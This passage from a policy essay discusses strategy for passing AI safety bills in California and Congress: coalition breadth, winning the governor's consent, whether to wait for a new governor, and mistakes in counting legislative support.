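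The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that supporters outside the legislature don't need to agree about why AI is dangerous. It cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. People who object to their power bills can be useful allies for someone worried about human extinction, because both want companies held accountable. The essay also questions whether such intermittent pressure lasts long enough to produce effective safeguards.

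A more serious objection is that such allies may not accept the deal that would make a law possible. In *the flood*, Leicht describes the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws as almost impossibly broad. It was very good at blocking, but Leicht argues that most of its members, including child safety groups and labour unions, would never trade preemption for narrow safety rules. If that is right, the alliance can protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act but can't negotiate the federal law that Cruz or Trump might accept. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, communities fighting data centres, and researchers worried about superintelligence.

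Broadening the coalition reduces a bill's content only when the new allies want something in return. A union might endorse incident reporting as written, without asking for any concessions. But if it wants job protections added, the change may bring in ten legislators and a new set of opponents, and it gives the governor another reason to veto the bill. Sponsors of a safety bill should therefore welcome any supporter who will accept the text, and be much more careful about adding provisions to attract more.

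Public support may also win a governor's consent when a large legislative majority can't. Governors receive hundreds of bills each year that passed by wide margins, but few that large numbers of voters have heard of. Moderate public interest wasn't enough for SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed despite favourable polls and Hollywood's backing. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by December 2026 he was promising to speed up tougher rules as public fear of AI companies grew.

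For a California bill, the evidence favours prioritising the governor's consent and keeping the legislative coalition fairly small, because additional legislators rarely change the outcome. In Congress, sponsors need support from both parties from the start, and should look for Republicans whose backing might also make the president more likely to sign.

### Waiting for an election or an event

Sponsors who dislike both options can wait for a different executive. Suppose again that the weaker bill has a strictness of 6 and an 86 percent chance of becoming law now, and that passing it would rule out the strong one. Waiting for the next governor means two years without any law, about as long as sponsors at the start of 2025 would have had to wait for Newsom to leave office. Over eight years, the weaker bill is worth 0.86 × 6 × 8, or about 41. The strong bill has a strictness of 8 but would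 be in force for only six of those years, so it is worth 8 × 6, or 48, times its chance of becoming law. Waiting is better only if that chance is above 86 percent, which is higher than anyone could sensibly estimate for an unknown governor. If the greatest danger comes late in the period, the two lost years matter less and the case for waiting is stronger.

Candidates often make their positions hard to judge before an election. In July 2026, experts told the Daily Bruin that the state's approach might change (*California's AI regulations could shift with November governor's race, experts say*, 2026). But in late September, neither Xavier Becerra, the Democrat, nor Steve Hilton, the Republican, would commit to the safety guidelines Newsom had just set out, though both called AI safety important (LAist, *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines*, 2026). Becerra promised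 legislation only after he had won.

A new governor may also behave much like the old one. *Why Do Governors Issue Vetoes?*, a study of 48 states from 1971 to 2002, found that vetoes depended mainly on the governor's formal powers, party control of the legislature, and the electoral cycle, and less on personal characteristics. Becerra will have the same powers as Newsom and a legislature controlled by the same party, so his overall veto rate will probably be similar. He could still treat a particular bill differently, and on AI he has already asked for more than Newsom did in 2024.

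Events can also change a sitting governor's position, as they did with Newsom in 2026, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Sponsors can't control such events, but they can pass a bill the governor will accept now and keep a stronger one drafted, with its costs worked out, in case the governor's position shifts.

### Four mistakes to check for

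- **Counting only the last vote.** A bill has to survive its committees first. In California, 22 senators from both parties signed on as co-authors of a bill on fentanyl, one more than the Senate needs to pass a bill. It died in the Public Safety Committee because four Democrats didn't vote, according to CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill*.

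- **Treating silence as support.** California lawmakers often oppose a bill by not voting on it, a practice known in the Capitol as "laying off", according to Livermore Vine. A sponsor should count a member as a yes only after the member has said so, and should ask which version of the bill the promise covers.

- **Reading a lopsided vote as firm support.** In 2023, a bill on making schools resilient to climate change passed by 76 to 1 and 39 to 0, according to The American Prospect (2023). Newsom vetoed it, and nobody overrode him. The useful number is how many members would vote for the bill again after the governor had rejected it.

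- **Planning for an override that custom rules out.** Before giving up anything for the 54th vote in the Assembly, sponsors should ask the leaders of both chambers whether they would support an override. If either one won't say yes, the override term in the formula is close to zero, and the concession would be better spent on the governor.
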